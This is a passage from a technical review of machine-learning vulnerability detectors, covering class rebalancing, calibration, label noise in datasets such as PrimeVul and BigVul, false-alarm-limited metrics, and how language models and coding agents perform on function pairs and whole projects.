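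### Damage to calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the functions given a probability of 10% are vulnerable. Rebalancing breaks this match. In the example, a detector trained on balanced data gives a probability of 90% to functions of which only 22% are vulnerable. A user who applies the cost-based threshold to these probabilities will flag far too many functions.

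If b is known, solving the earlier formula for p recovers the original probability:

p = b × p_s / (1 − p_s + b × p_s)

The correction is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), because under-sampling divides the odds by b and the correction multiplies them by b. The correction therefore subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every score, ln(32) ≈ 3.5 in the example.

Elkan proved a version that holds for any change in prevalence. The corrected odds equal the original odds multiplied by the new prevalence odds and divided by the old prevalence odds. A score of 90% from balanced training becomes 20% in a collection where 2.7% of functions are vulnerable, and 1.8% where one in 500 is. A team can therefore reuse one detector on projects with different prevalences, as long as vulnerable code looks the same across projects and secure code does too.

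The new prevalence is often unknown. The expectation–maximisation algorithm can estimate it from the detector's outputs on unlabelled samples. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. On the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, correcting for the estimated prevalence reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points. This correction cannot repair probabilities that were wrong for other reasons, and recalibrating with labelled samples reduced the gap much further.

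### Evidence from medicine

Some of the clearest tests come from medicine, where calibration matters because doctors act on predicted risks. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained logistic regression models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They had data on 3,369 patients, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour.

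With the original training data and a threshold of 0.5, recall was about 30%, and the models correctly cleared 96% of the patients with benign tumours. Random under-sampling, random over-sampling and SMOTE raised recall to between 69% and 75%, but lowering the threshold to 0.192, the prevalence in the training data, had the same effect. With either approach, the models cleared between 74% and 78% of the benign cases. ROC AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout.

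The rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. If doctors had used them to refer every patient with a predicted risk above 30%, the result would have been worse than referring nobody, by the study's measure, which weighs unnecessary referrals against correct ones.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, prevalence and number of predictors. They measured overestimation with the calibration intercept, which is roughly the amount that one must add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. Under the theory, full balancing should produce an intercept of ln(π/(1 − π)). The observed values fit this well:

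| Prevalence | Intercept expected from the theory | Median intercepts after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, and their median ROC AUC was never lower than that of the rebalanced models. Shifting all the log-odds by a constant corrected the intercepts in nearly every scenario, except for a model with 24 predictors trained on only about 50 samples after under-sampling.

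These simulations favour the theory because the outcomes came from a logistic model, so logistic regression could recover the true probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and a wider range of models. Random over-sampling lowered ROC AUC by 0.002 and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01, while under-sampling did not change it significantly. All three methods made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

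One of the models was a neural network that predicted diabetes from 253,680 survey responses, 13.9% of them from people with diabetes. Its ROC AUC was 0.83 without rebalancing and between 0.80 and 0.82 with it. After under-sampling, its calibration intercept was −1.83, almost exactly the theoretical value of −1.82. After SMOTE, the intercept was −1.47 and the predictions were also too extreme, which a constant shift cannot correct.

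The one exception to the pattern was a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Under-sampling raised its ROC AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the improvement probably did not extend to the cases it ranked as highest risk.

### Recalibrating after SMOTE

Because SMOTE changes more than the class ratio, the formula with b cannot undo its effects. The alternative is to learn a correction from labelled samples with the original class mix. Platt scaling, for instance, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities.

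Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied Platt scaling to ensembles of decision trees on five datasets. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.021 with SMOTE followed by Platt scaling. SMOTE alone raised ROC AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but adding Platt scaling lowered it to 0.848, partly because Platt scaling needed 30% of the training data. The combination therefore ranked samples no better than a model trained on the original data.

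Under-sampling raised the calibration error to 0.186 on average, and from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive. Liu attributes the 0.395 mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 samples, because a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly. But a balanced random subsample is also under-sampled, so the comparison cannot be used to separate the effect of size from the effect of the changed class mix.

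Platt scaling is not always enough to calibrate a model after under-sampling either. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, found that the method may be appropriate if it could also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a more flexible curve to the log-odds.

### Where the proof stops

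The proof concerns a classifier that knows the true probabilities. Real models estimate them from limited data, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues showed that under-sampling can then change the ranking. It has two opposite effects:

- It leaves fewer training samples, so the estimates become noisier.
- It stretches the gaps between low probabilities, so noise is less likely to put two samples in the wrong order.

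The stretching factor is the slope of p_s as a function of p. The ranking of samples with similar probabilities improves if this factor exceeds the growth in the noise:

b / (p + b(1 − p))² > √(ν_s / ν)

Here ν is the variance of the estimation errors before under-sampling and ν_s is the variance afterwards. With 32 secure functions for every vulnerable one, full balancing widens the gaps between nearby probabilities about 8.5 times around 3% and narrows them by the same factor around 50%. Under-sampling may therefore improve the ranking of unlikely candidates but worsen the ranking of the strongest ones.

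In a simulation with 5% positives, the condition held for 89% of the test samples. For those samples, full balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. But the condition assumes that errors are the same size at every probability. If they are the same size on the log-odds scale, under-sampling shifts all the scores equally without spreading them apart.

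The effect of rebalancing also depends on how a model learns. Elkan pointed out that some methods for growing decision trees choose the same splits whatever the class ratio, while the usual pruning methods depend heavily on it and can leave a tree that never predicts the rare class. Elkan advised training on the data as given, avoiding such pruning and setting the threshold afterwards. In Liu's experiments, random over-sampling raised calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.064, far less than under-sampling did, although the proof treats the two methods as equivalent. Models that fit individual training samples very closely may change little when those samples are repeated.

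A neural network leaves the most room for exceptions because it learns its own features. Training on a different class mix can lead it to learn different features and therefore rank examples differently. The proof doesn't rule this out or show whether the new ranking would be better.

### Tests on neural networks

McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested the equivalence on TabPFN-2.5. This network receives labelled examples as part of its input and classifies new samples without further training. Across 11 datasets, average balanced accuracy was:

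| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.710 |
| Threshold set to the prevalence | 0.793 |
| Under-sampling | 0.779 |
| Synthetic samples | 0.691 |
| Random over-sampling | 0.621 |

Under-sampling and moving the threshold had similar effects, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts the same for over-sampling, but it did worse than no correction. McDowell and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the repeated samples too closely. Since TabPFN's weights never change, these experiments cannot show whether rebalancing helps a network learn better features.

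When a network is trained on the data, re-weighting may not even move the operating point. A large enough network can fit every training sample and bring all the losses close to zero, so the weights on those losses hardly matter. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found no difference between weighted and unweighted losses when deep networks classified an imbalanced set of images. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. However, weighting clearly affected the code models that Guo and colleagues trained, raising CodeBERT's recall on QEMU.

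Other results suggest that changing the loss can do more than move a threshold. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses on single-cell data. Class-balanced loss raised precision on rare classes by 0.031 and recall by 0.054, averaged over nine settings. Logit adjustment, which shifts each class's score according to its frequency, raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six.

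*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) challenges the equivalence most directly. It compares threshold tuning with and without SMOTE on 45 classification tasks. The table shows the average change in F1 relative to an untreated model with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Threshold tuning alone | SMOTE and threshold tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
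| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

For three of the four models, SMOTE added nothing to threshold tuning. For the neural network, it added 0.135. Both versions of the network had a tuned threshold, so this gain is hard to explain unless SMOTE improved the ranking. However, thirty of the tasks used synthetic data, and ten of the others came from a single collection of handwritten digits. The network also stopped training once its results on held-out data stopped improving. If accuracy was the criterion, training on the original data may have ended before the network learned to recognise the rare class, and a different stopping rule might have helped as much as SMOTE did.

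Musayev's results also show that threshold tuning helps less when positives are very rare. Its average benefit was 0.120 when there were between 15 and 40 negatives for every positive, but only 0.045 when there were more than 100, probably because the validation data then contain too few positives to locate the best threshold reliably. The cost-based formula avoids this search, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities, and checking calibration also takes labelled positives.

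## The case for testing at a fixed, low false-alarm rate

Both sides of the dispute over rebalancing rely on test scores, but Ding and colleagues argue that most published scores for vulnerability detectors are too inflated to be reliable. They blame the datasets, which contain wrong labels and duplicates, and the usual measures, which do not show how many false alarms a detector raises. They propose testing on cleaner data and counting the flaws a detector still misses when its false-positive rate is kept very low.

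### Wrong labels and leaked answers

The labels in most large datasets come from security fixes. A program collects commits (recorded changes to a codebase) that fix a vulnerability, then labels the old version of every function they changed as vulnerable and the new version as secure. But developers often change other functions in the same commit, for instance to adjust how they call the repaired one, so the program labels those as vulnerable too.

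To see how often this happens, Ding and colleagues drew 50 functions labeled vulnerable at random from each of several datasets. Three of the researchers judged every function and settled disagreements by majority vote. The team took the figures for BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from an earlier study. They also counted how many vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data.

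| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that are correct | Test functions copied from training data |
|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | not measured |
| CrossVul | 48% | not measured |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| SVEN | 94% | not measured |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 functions per dataset. CodeXGLUE's true figure could be from about 14% to 37%, which is still far below the figure for SVEN, a small dataset that experts labelled by hand. Nobody checked the "secure" labels.

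Some of the evidence on rebalancing comes from these datasets. Guo and colleagues used CodeXGLUE, and MARGIN's F1 of 90% was measured on BigVul. If three in four "vulnerable" labels are wrong, over-sampling mostly duplicates secure functions.

Random splitting is another problem because it can put code from 2019 in the training set and code from 2015 in the test set, which couldn't happen in real use. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

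### How PrimeVul avoids these problems

PrimeVul combines the commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul but labels them more strictly. A function counts as vulnerable if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is the only function that a security fix changed. In the manual check, 86% of these labels were correct.
- The US National Vulnerability Database names the function in its description of the flaw, or names the file and the fix changed no other function in it. Here 92% were correct.

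Ding and colleagues removed duplicates by stripping out spaces and line breaks and comparing what remained. They then sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing, keeping functions from the same commit together. The full dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 secure functions from 755 projects.

The secure functions are repaired versions of vulnerable ones and unchanged functions from the same commits. The test set's prevalence of 2.7% therefore reflects how Ding and colleagues collected the data, and the prevalence in a whole project may be very different.

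### Misses at a 0.5% limit

Ding and colleagues' Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) is the false-negative rate with the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%. On the PrimeVul test set, this cap allows 126 false alarms among the 25,216 secure functions. The tester lowers the detection threshold until the detector reaches that limit, then counts the vulnerable functions that still score below the threshold. A detector with a VD-S of 89% finds about 76 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raises 126 false alarms, so about 38% of its flags are correct.

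F1 can give a very different impression from the share of flaws a detector misses at a fixed false-alarm limit. When Ding and colleagues trained and tested CodeBERT on BigVul, its F1 was 62.88%, but it missed 81.77% of the flaws at the limit. The two measures also ranked the models differently. StarCoder2 had the best F1 on BigVul, 68.26%, but missed 69% of the flaws at the limit, while UniXcoder had an F1 of 65.46% and missed 62%.

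Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on C and C++ code and tested it on 2,740 Java samples. Its false-positive rate was 76% before training, 87% after training on a small dataset and 100% after training on a large one. F1 stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 throughout, close to the 0.68 that comes from flagging every sample in that test set.

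### A flawed function against its fix

Ding and colleagues' other test pairs a vulnerable function with its very similar repaired version. The detector judges each one separately, so it can get both right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by flagging only the repaired version. A detector that relies on superficial features of the text will usually give both versions the same verdict.

Ding and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 got 12.9% of the pairs right when it reasoned step by step. Random guessing got 22.7%, so they concluded that GPT-4 was no better than guessing.

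Cichoń and Dmitruk object to that baseline. A program that flags functions at random with probability p gets a share p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses an equal share. A coin toss scores 25% only because it flags half of all functions, and a program that flags 90% of them at random would score 9%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives zero for random flagging at any rate. GPT-4 scored 4.6 percentage points by this measure, with 73 pairs right and 47 reversed, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. It could tell flawed code from fixed code slightly better than random guessing, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

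### StarCoder2 on old and new data

The best-known result from the PrimeVul paper is the collapse of StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Missed at the 0.5% limit | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% | 35.23% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% | 0.89% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |

F1 falls when prevalence falls, so a drop in F1 does not by itself prove that a model has failed. But recall, which does not depend on prevalence, also fell here. Among the paired functions, the model trained on BigVul flagged 77% of the vulnerable ones in BigVul and under 2% of those in PrimeVul. The model must therefore have learned patterns that hold in BigVul but not in PrimeVul. The experiment cannot separate the effects of duplicates, wrong labels and newer code.

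PrimeVul's remaining label errors cannot explain the poor results either. If 8% to 14% of its "vulnerable" labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would appear to miss that share of them, but StarCoder2 missed almost 90%.

### Class weights under the limit

Ding and colleagues tested whether class imbalance was to blame, since PrimeVul has about 32 secure functions for every vulnerable one. They retrained UniXcoder, weighting errors on vulnerable functions 5, 20, 30 or 40 times as heavily as errors on secure ones. F1 rose from 21.4% to 24.5% at one of these weights, but the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%. At the 0.5% false-alarm limit, the model still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions at every weight.

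With 695 vulnerable functions, the miss rate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the small differences between weights mean little. The pattern is consistent with the weights mainly making the model flag more code. F1 rose because the default threshold of 0.5 had been too strict, and the gain disappeared once every version had the same false-alarm limit.

Ding and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the experiment helps to rule out class imbalance as the cause. They tried one remedy on one model and measured misses at one very strict false-alarm limit, so the weights could have improved the ranking of functions further down the list. Heavier weights also don't add the variety that more vulnerable functions would.

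### Testing on whole codebases

Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) go further in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* and test detectors on every function in a project. (Their lead author is not the Chakraborty who led the work on ReVeal.) Their dataset, Real-Vul, covers ten projects, including Chromium and Linux. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, which they call "uncertain" because some may contain undiscovered flaws.

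The first test used detectors trained on older datasets. LineVul's precision fell from 96% on BigVul to 1% on Real-Vul, where it raised 114,629 false alarms, although its recall rose from 84% to 90%. Lower prevalence explains only part of the fall in precision. The published figures imply that LineVul's false-positive rate also rose, from about 1% on the secure functions in BigVul to about 11% on the ordinary project code in Real-Vul.

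The paper reports a ROC AUC of 0.58 for LineVul, which is inconsistent with the model's reported accuracy and recall. When flaws are this rare, an accuracy of 89% means a false-positive rate of about 11%, and any ROC curve that passes through 11% false positives and 90% recall has an area of at least 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.80. LineVul's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other, though. The dataset's size is also unclear, because one table lists about 271,000 functions in the ten projects while the text mentions 1.68 million "uncertain" functions.

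Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the detectors on Real-Vul itself. With the natural class mix, LineVul detected no vulnerabilities. After random under-sampling, it had 99% recall and 11% precision, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1%. ROC AUC would show whether under-sampling had improved LineVul's ranking, but the reported value of 0.514 is inconsistent with that recall and false-positive rate, which require at least 0.98.

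A recall of 99% is suspicious. Real-Vul takes its functions labelled vulnerable from BigVul, where only about a quarter of those labels are correct. If that rate holds for these ten projects, LineVul cannot have flagged 99% of these functions by recognising vulnerabilities. The functions labelled vulnerable came from BigVul's records and the others from fresh copies of the projects, so LineVul may have learned to tell the two sources apart.

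### Current language models on function pairs

The models in the PrimeVul paper are old, but newer ones have made little progress on its paired test. On a sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs, the seven main models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested got between 7% and 18% right, compared with GPT-4's 12.9% two years earlier. The table gives results for four of these models on Cichoń and Dmitruk's larger set of 1,000 pairs.

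| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Seven models with extra security training did no better than the rest. The best result that Cichoń and Dmitruk found in the literature was 64% on PrimeVul's pairs, from a multi-agent system that first writes down how the code should behave.

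The paired test may be harsher than it looks. Some pairs are impossible to judge without seeing the rest of the program, and nobody has measured how well human experts do on them.

The models' internal states contain more information than their verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations. It ranked the flawed version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length. But when the fix had removed code instead of adding it, the typical figure was only 55%. The probe had probably learned to detect the kinds of checks that fixes add.

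*Reva* (2026) builds a detector on the same idea. In the developers' own cross-validation on PrimeVul's pairs, the detector with GLM-5.3-Flash as its underlying model was about 66% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. If the errors fell equally on both classes, the false-positive rate would be about 34%, or 68 times the limit that Ding and colleagues set.

Comparing language models is difficult because their error rates depend on the prompt. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different instructions. One prompt mentioned the damage a missed flaw could do, and another mentioned the delays false alarms cause. The first prompt raised Llama 3.3's recall by 35 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 37. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 14 and 19 points. Precision stayed close to one half, the prevalence in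 this test.

The wording of a prompt therefore works like a crude threshold. If a study reports only a model's recall, the result may reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities. VD-S would solve this problem, but it requires a score for each function, and many language models return only a verdict. Ding and colleagues tested the GPT models only on pairs.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports a company's comparison of its own detector with six general models on 78 vulnerable and 72 secure functions. The general models had false-positive rates between 15% and 46%, and the company's detector had 9.7%. The company's detector raised only 4 fewer false alarms than the best general model, Codex 5.3 (7 versus 11). One false alarm among 72 secure functions is a rate of 1.4%, so a test of this size cannot show whether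 any model meets a 0.5% limit. At PrimeVul's prevalence, Codex 5.3's error rates would give a precision of about 13%.

Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, but the provider's safeguards blocked their requests as a cybersecurity risk. Few results exist for the strongest models, and the results reported here may understate what current systems can do.

### Current agents on whole projects

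Language models do much better when they can explore a whole project. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two general coding agents that can search files and run commands, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They first measured how many of 265 known vulnerabilities each agent found. They then ran the agents on 24 current open-source projects or modules and estimated what share of the warnings was false.

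| Tool | C/C++: recall | Precision | Java: recall | Precision | False warnings in current C/C++ projects | In current Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% | 40% | 64% | 52% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 27% | 82% | 33% | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 86% | 77% |

Both agents found far more of the known flaws than the static analyzer CodeQL, and did better than most of the specialised tools that combine language models with static analysis. One of these tools, RepoAudit, found only 2 of the 110 flaws in C and C++ using the same GPT-5.4 model as Codex. The agents' recall may be somewhat inflated, because the known flaws are public and the models could have seen the fixes in training. Their precision is probably understated, because Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it did not match a known flaw, even if it pointed to a real one.

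Codex's 9% is less impressive than it looks, because it is only 2 false warnings out of 22 and Codex itself decided which were false. Li and colleagues checked 621 of these decisions across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them. But a detector that judges its own warnings may repeat the mistakes that produced them.

Still, Codex raised only three warnings in the 3.9 million lines of the Linux network drivers, so its false-alarm rate per function must be far below 0.5%. Agents have also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested software. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 22 in Firefox, 14 of them severe. Evidently, a model can do poorly on isolated function pairs and still be useful in practice.

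### What a 0.5% limit means in practice

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable false-positive rate varies from case to case. One reason is the amount of code. Going by Real-Vul's function counts, which may be too low, a detector at the limit would raise this many false alarms in one scan:

| Project | Functions not known to be vulnerable | False alarms at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper | 229 | 1 |
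| FFmpeg | 6,986 | 35 |
| Linux | 89,915 | 450 |
| Chromium | 149,920 | 750 |

A Jasper developer could check one false alarm quickly, and a much looser limit on the false-alarm rate would probably be fine. The Chromium team might find 750 false alarms too many to handle. But if the team scanned only new changes and those came to 200 functions a day, it would get about one false alarm a day.

The same VD-S can correspond to tolerable or hopelessly low precision, depending on how common vulnerable functions are. A detector that finds 11% of flaws at the false-alarm limit has a precision of about 38% on PrimeVul, but the formula from the first section gives only about 4% if one function in 500 is vulnerable.

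A strict limit can also be the wrong choice if missed flaws do serious harm. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises a detector's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 5% and its recall from 11% to 80%. At PrimeVul's prevalence, the detector raises about 2.4 additional false alarms for each additional flaw it finds, which most teams would accept. At a prevalence of one in 500, it raises about 33, and the decision depends on how long a false alarm takes to check.

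PrimeVul makes the limit harder to meet than it would be in ordinary code because the test set contains the repaired versions of 564 vulnerable functions. A detector that recognised risky code perfectly but gave a flawed function and its fix the same score would raise a false alarm on the repaired version for about four in five of the flaws it found. Even with no other errors, it would reach the limit of 126 false alarms after finding about 22% of the flaws. It would do much better in a real project, which rarely contains both versions of a function. The tested models missed about 90% of the flaws, compared with 78% for this detector, so the repaired functions cannot explain all of their misses.

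Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate still makes sense, but the rate should depend on the amount of code, how common vulnerabilities are and how much time reviewers have. Reporting recall at several false-positive rates would let readers choose their own, though checking a very low rate requires a large sample of secure code.

### ROC AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve

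Researchers who do not want to commit to one limit usually report the area under a curve, and they disagree about which curve to use. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots for imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

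McDermott and colleagues derive what separates the two areas. Pick a random vulnerable sample and set the threshold t at its score. Let FPR(t) be the false-positive rate at that threshold, let flagged(t) be the share of all code above it, and let π be the prevalence. Averaging over the vulnerable samples gives:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

Area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / flagged(t)

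The only difference that depends on the detector is the division by flagged(t). This share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the list count more in the precision-recall area.

For example, suppose a test set has two vulnerable functions, ranked 2nd and 101st. Moving the first up one place raises the precision at its rank from 1/2 to 1, which raises the average over the two functions by 0.25. Moving the second up one place instead raises the precision at its rank from 2/101 to 2/100, which raises the average by about 0.0001. Either move raises ROC AUC by the same amount, because each puts one vulnerable function ahead of one additional secure function.

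The choice of metric should therefore depend on how people will use the detector, not on class imbalance alone. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms waste a lot of resources and only the top-ranked results matter, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive trials. A security team that can check 20 functions a week is in a similar position. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows yet how the detector will be used, or when misses are much worse than false alarms.

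The second recommendation is less convincing for large codebases. Half of the ROC plot covers false-positive rates above 50%, and no team would review half of Chromium, even to avoid missing a flaw. Ding and colleagues care about false-positive rates up to 0.5%, which cover only 0.5% of the plot. A detector could miss every flaw at a false-positive rate of 0.5% and still have a ROC AUC of 0.995.

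## Whether re-sampling improves a detector or only moves its threshold

The two views on rebalancing predict different results. If re-sampling only moves the threshold, the detector ranks code in the same order as before. ROC AUC should barely change, precision should fall as recall rises, and the 100 functions with the highest scores should include just as many vulnerable ones as before. If re-sampling improves what the model learns, ROC AUC should rise, and recall can improve without a loss of precision. Re-sampling could also make the ranking worse, since under-sampling deletes most of the secure code from the training data.

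A higher F1 does not show whether re-sampling improved the detector or only moved its threshold, because moving a badly placed threshold can also raise F1. For example, *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2024) reports that CodeBERT and Llama-3.1 had clearly better F1 and recall when at least 30% of their training data was vulnerable. Either a better detector or a moved threshold could explain this result. In addition, every training set had 25,000 functions, so raising the vulnerable share added new vulnerable functions, which re-sampling a fixed dataset cannot do.

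### Yang and colleagues' 1,680 training runs

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a much more informative test in *Does data sampling improve deep learning-based vulnerability detection?* They trained LineVul and three graph-based detectors (Devign, ReVeal and IVDetect) using three datasets: BigVul (5.9% vulnerable), the Chromium and Debian data that ReVeal's developers had used to test it (about 9%), and a nearly balanced set of functions from FFmpeg and QEMU (45%).

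Yang and colleagues compared training on the original data with six kinds of re-sampling. Random over-sampling and random under-sampling changed the raw code before training. The other four changed the learned vectors: over-sampling, under-sampling, SMOTE, and one-sided selection, which deletes secure samples that are redundant or very close to vulnerable ones. They ran each of the 84 combinations on 20 random splits, for a total of 1,680 runs that took over 10,200 GPU hours. Besides the usual measures, they reported precision among the 10, 20, 50 and 100 top-ranked functions.

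They recommend random over-sampling of raw code, which had the best F1 in 7 of the 12 detector-dataset pairs. Under-sampling raw code usually gave the highest recall on the imbalanced data. One-sided selection did little because it deleted few samples and left BigVul with 16 secure functions for every vulnerable one.

The table shows the results for raw code on the two imbalanced datasets, in order of the recall that each detector had without re-sampling.

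| Detector and data | Recall, original data | ROC AUC: original | Over-sampled | Under-sampled | Precision in top 100: original | Over-sampled | Under-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVDetect, BigVul | 0% | 0.461 | 0.770 | 0.679 | 0% | 15% | 12% |
| IVDetect, Chromium and Debian | 0.01% | 0.402 | 0.710 | 0.718 | 0% | 43% | 31% |
| LineVul, BigVul | 0.2% | 0.554 | 0.745 | 0.825 | 5% | 90% | 59% |
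| ReVeal, BigVul | 11% | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.684 | 58% | 44% | 24% |
| ReVeal, Chromium and Debian | 12% | 0.583 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 48% | 58% | 40% |
| Devign, Chromium and Debian | 19% | 0.711 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 54% | 79% | 33% |
| Devign, BigVul | 20% | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.687 | 59% | 49% | 15% |
| LineVul, Chromium and Debian | 25% | 0.775 | 0.811 | 0.841 | 63% | 91% | 49% |

### Two detectors on BigVul

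On BigVul, under-sampling appears at first to have only moved Devign's threshold. It raised recall from 0.201 to 0.682 and cut precision from 0.326 to 0.100, while ROC AUC hardly changed, from 0.701 to 0.687. These figures imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to about 38%.

But precision in the top 100 fell from 59% to 15%. Changing the threshold cannot reorder the list, so under-sampling made Devign worse at ranking vulnerable functions near the top. This barely affects ROC AUC because the top 100 are only 0.3% of the test set's roughly 36,000 functions. Similarly, in the clinical models of Andersen and colleagues, over-sampling and under-sampling each lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.1 while barely changing ROC AUC.

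LineVul, by contrast, flagged almost nothing without re-sampling, and its ROC AUC of 0.554 was close to guessing. Over-sampling raised ROC AUC to 0.745 and under-sampling raised it to 0.825, so both changed what LineVul learned. Extra training does not explain the gains, because over-sampling nearly doubled the number of samples LineVul processed, while under-sampling cut it by 88% and raised ROC AUC more.

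Re-sampling the learned vectors with SMOTE, over-sampling or under-sampling raised LineVul's recall from 0.2% to between 50% and 59%, but ROC AUC stayed between 0.53 and 0.54. Precision was between 6% and 8%, barely above the prevalence. F1 still rose from 0.005 to about 0.11, which would look like a large improvement in a study that reported only F1. Balancing helped LineVul only when CodeBERT, the language model inside it, was also trained on the balanced data.

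### Rescuing a failed model or adjusting a working one

Re-sampling may rescue training that has collapsed but mostly trade precision for recall in a model that has already learned something, which would reconcile these results. Most of the table fits this explanation. The three detectors that had flagged almost nothing gained between 0.19 and 0.32 in ROC AUC with re-sampling. In three of the other five cases, ROC AUC changed by less than 0.02.

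Studies outside software suggest the same. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) tested 91 over-sampling methods on tabular data. The median F1 rose by 0.06, while the median change in ROC AUC was −0.0002. The largest gains came where the model trained without over-sampling predicted only the common class. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) likewise found that over-sampling helped at a fixed threshold of 0.5 but not once the threshold had been optimised. However, the 2026 study used logistic regression and boosted trees, which, unlike LineVul, do not learn their own features.

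Two cases in the table don't fit so neatly. On the Chromium and Debian data, ReVeal and LineVul had both learned something without re-sampling, yet re-sampling raised their ROC AUC by 0.04 to 0.09. Over-sampling improved LineVul on every measure, including precision (from 40% to 44%) and recall (from 25% to 51%). This is the study's best evidence that re-sampling can improve a working detector. However, Yang and colleagues report only averages over runs, and an average recall of 25% could mix runs that worked with runs that collapsed.

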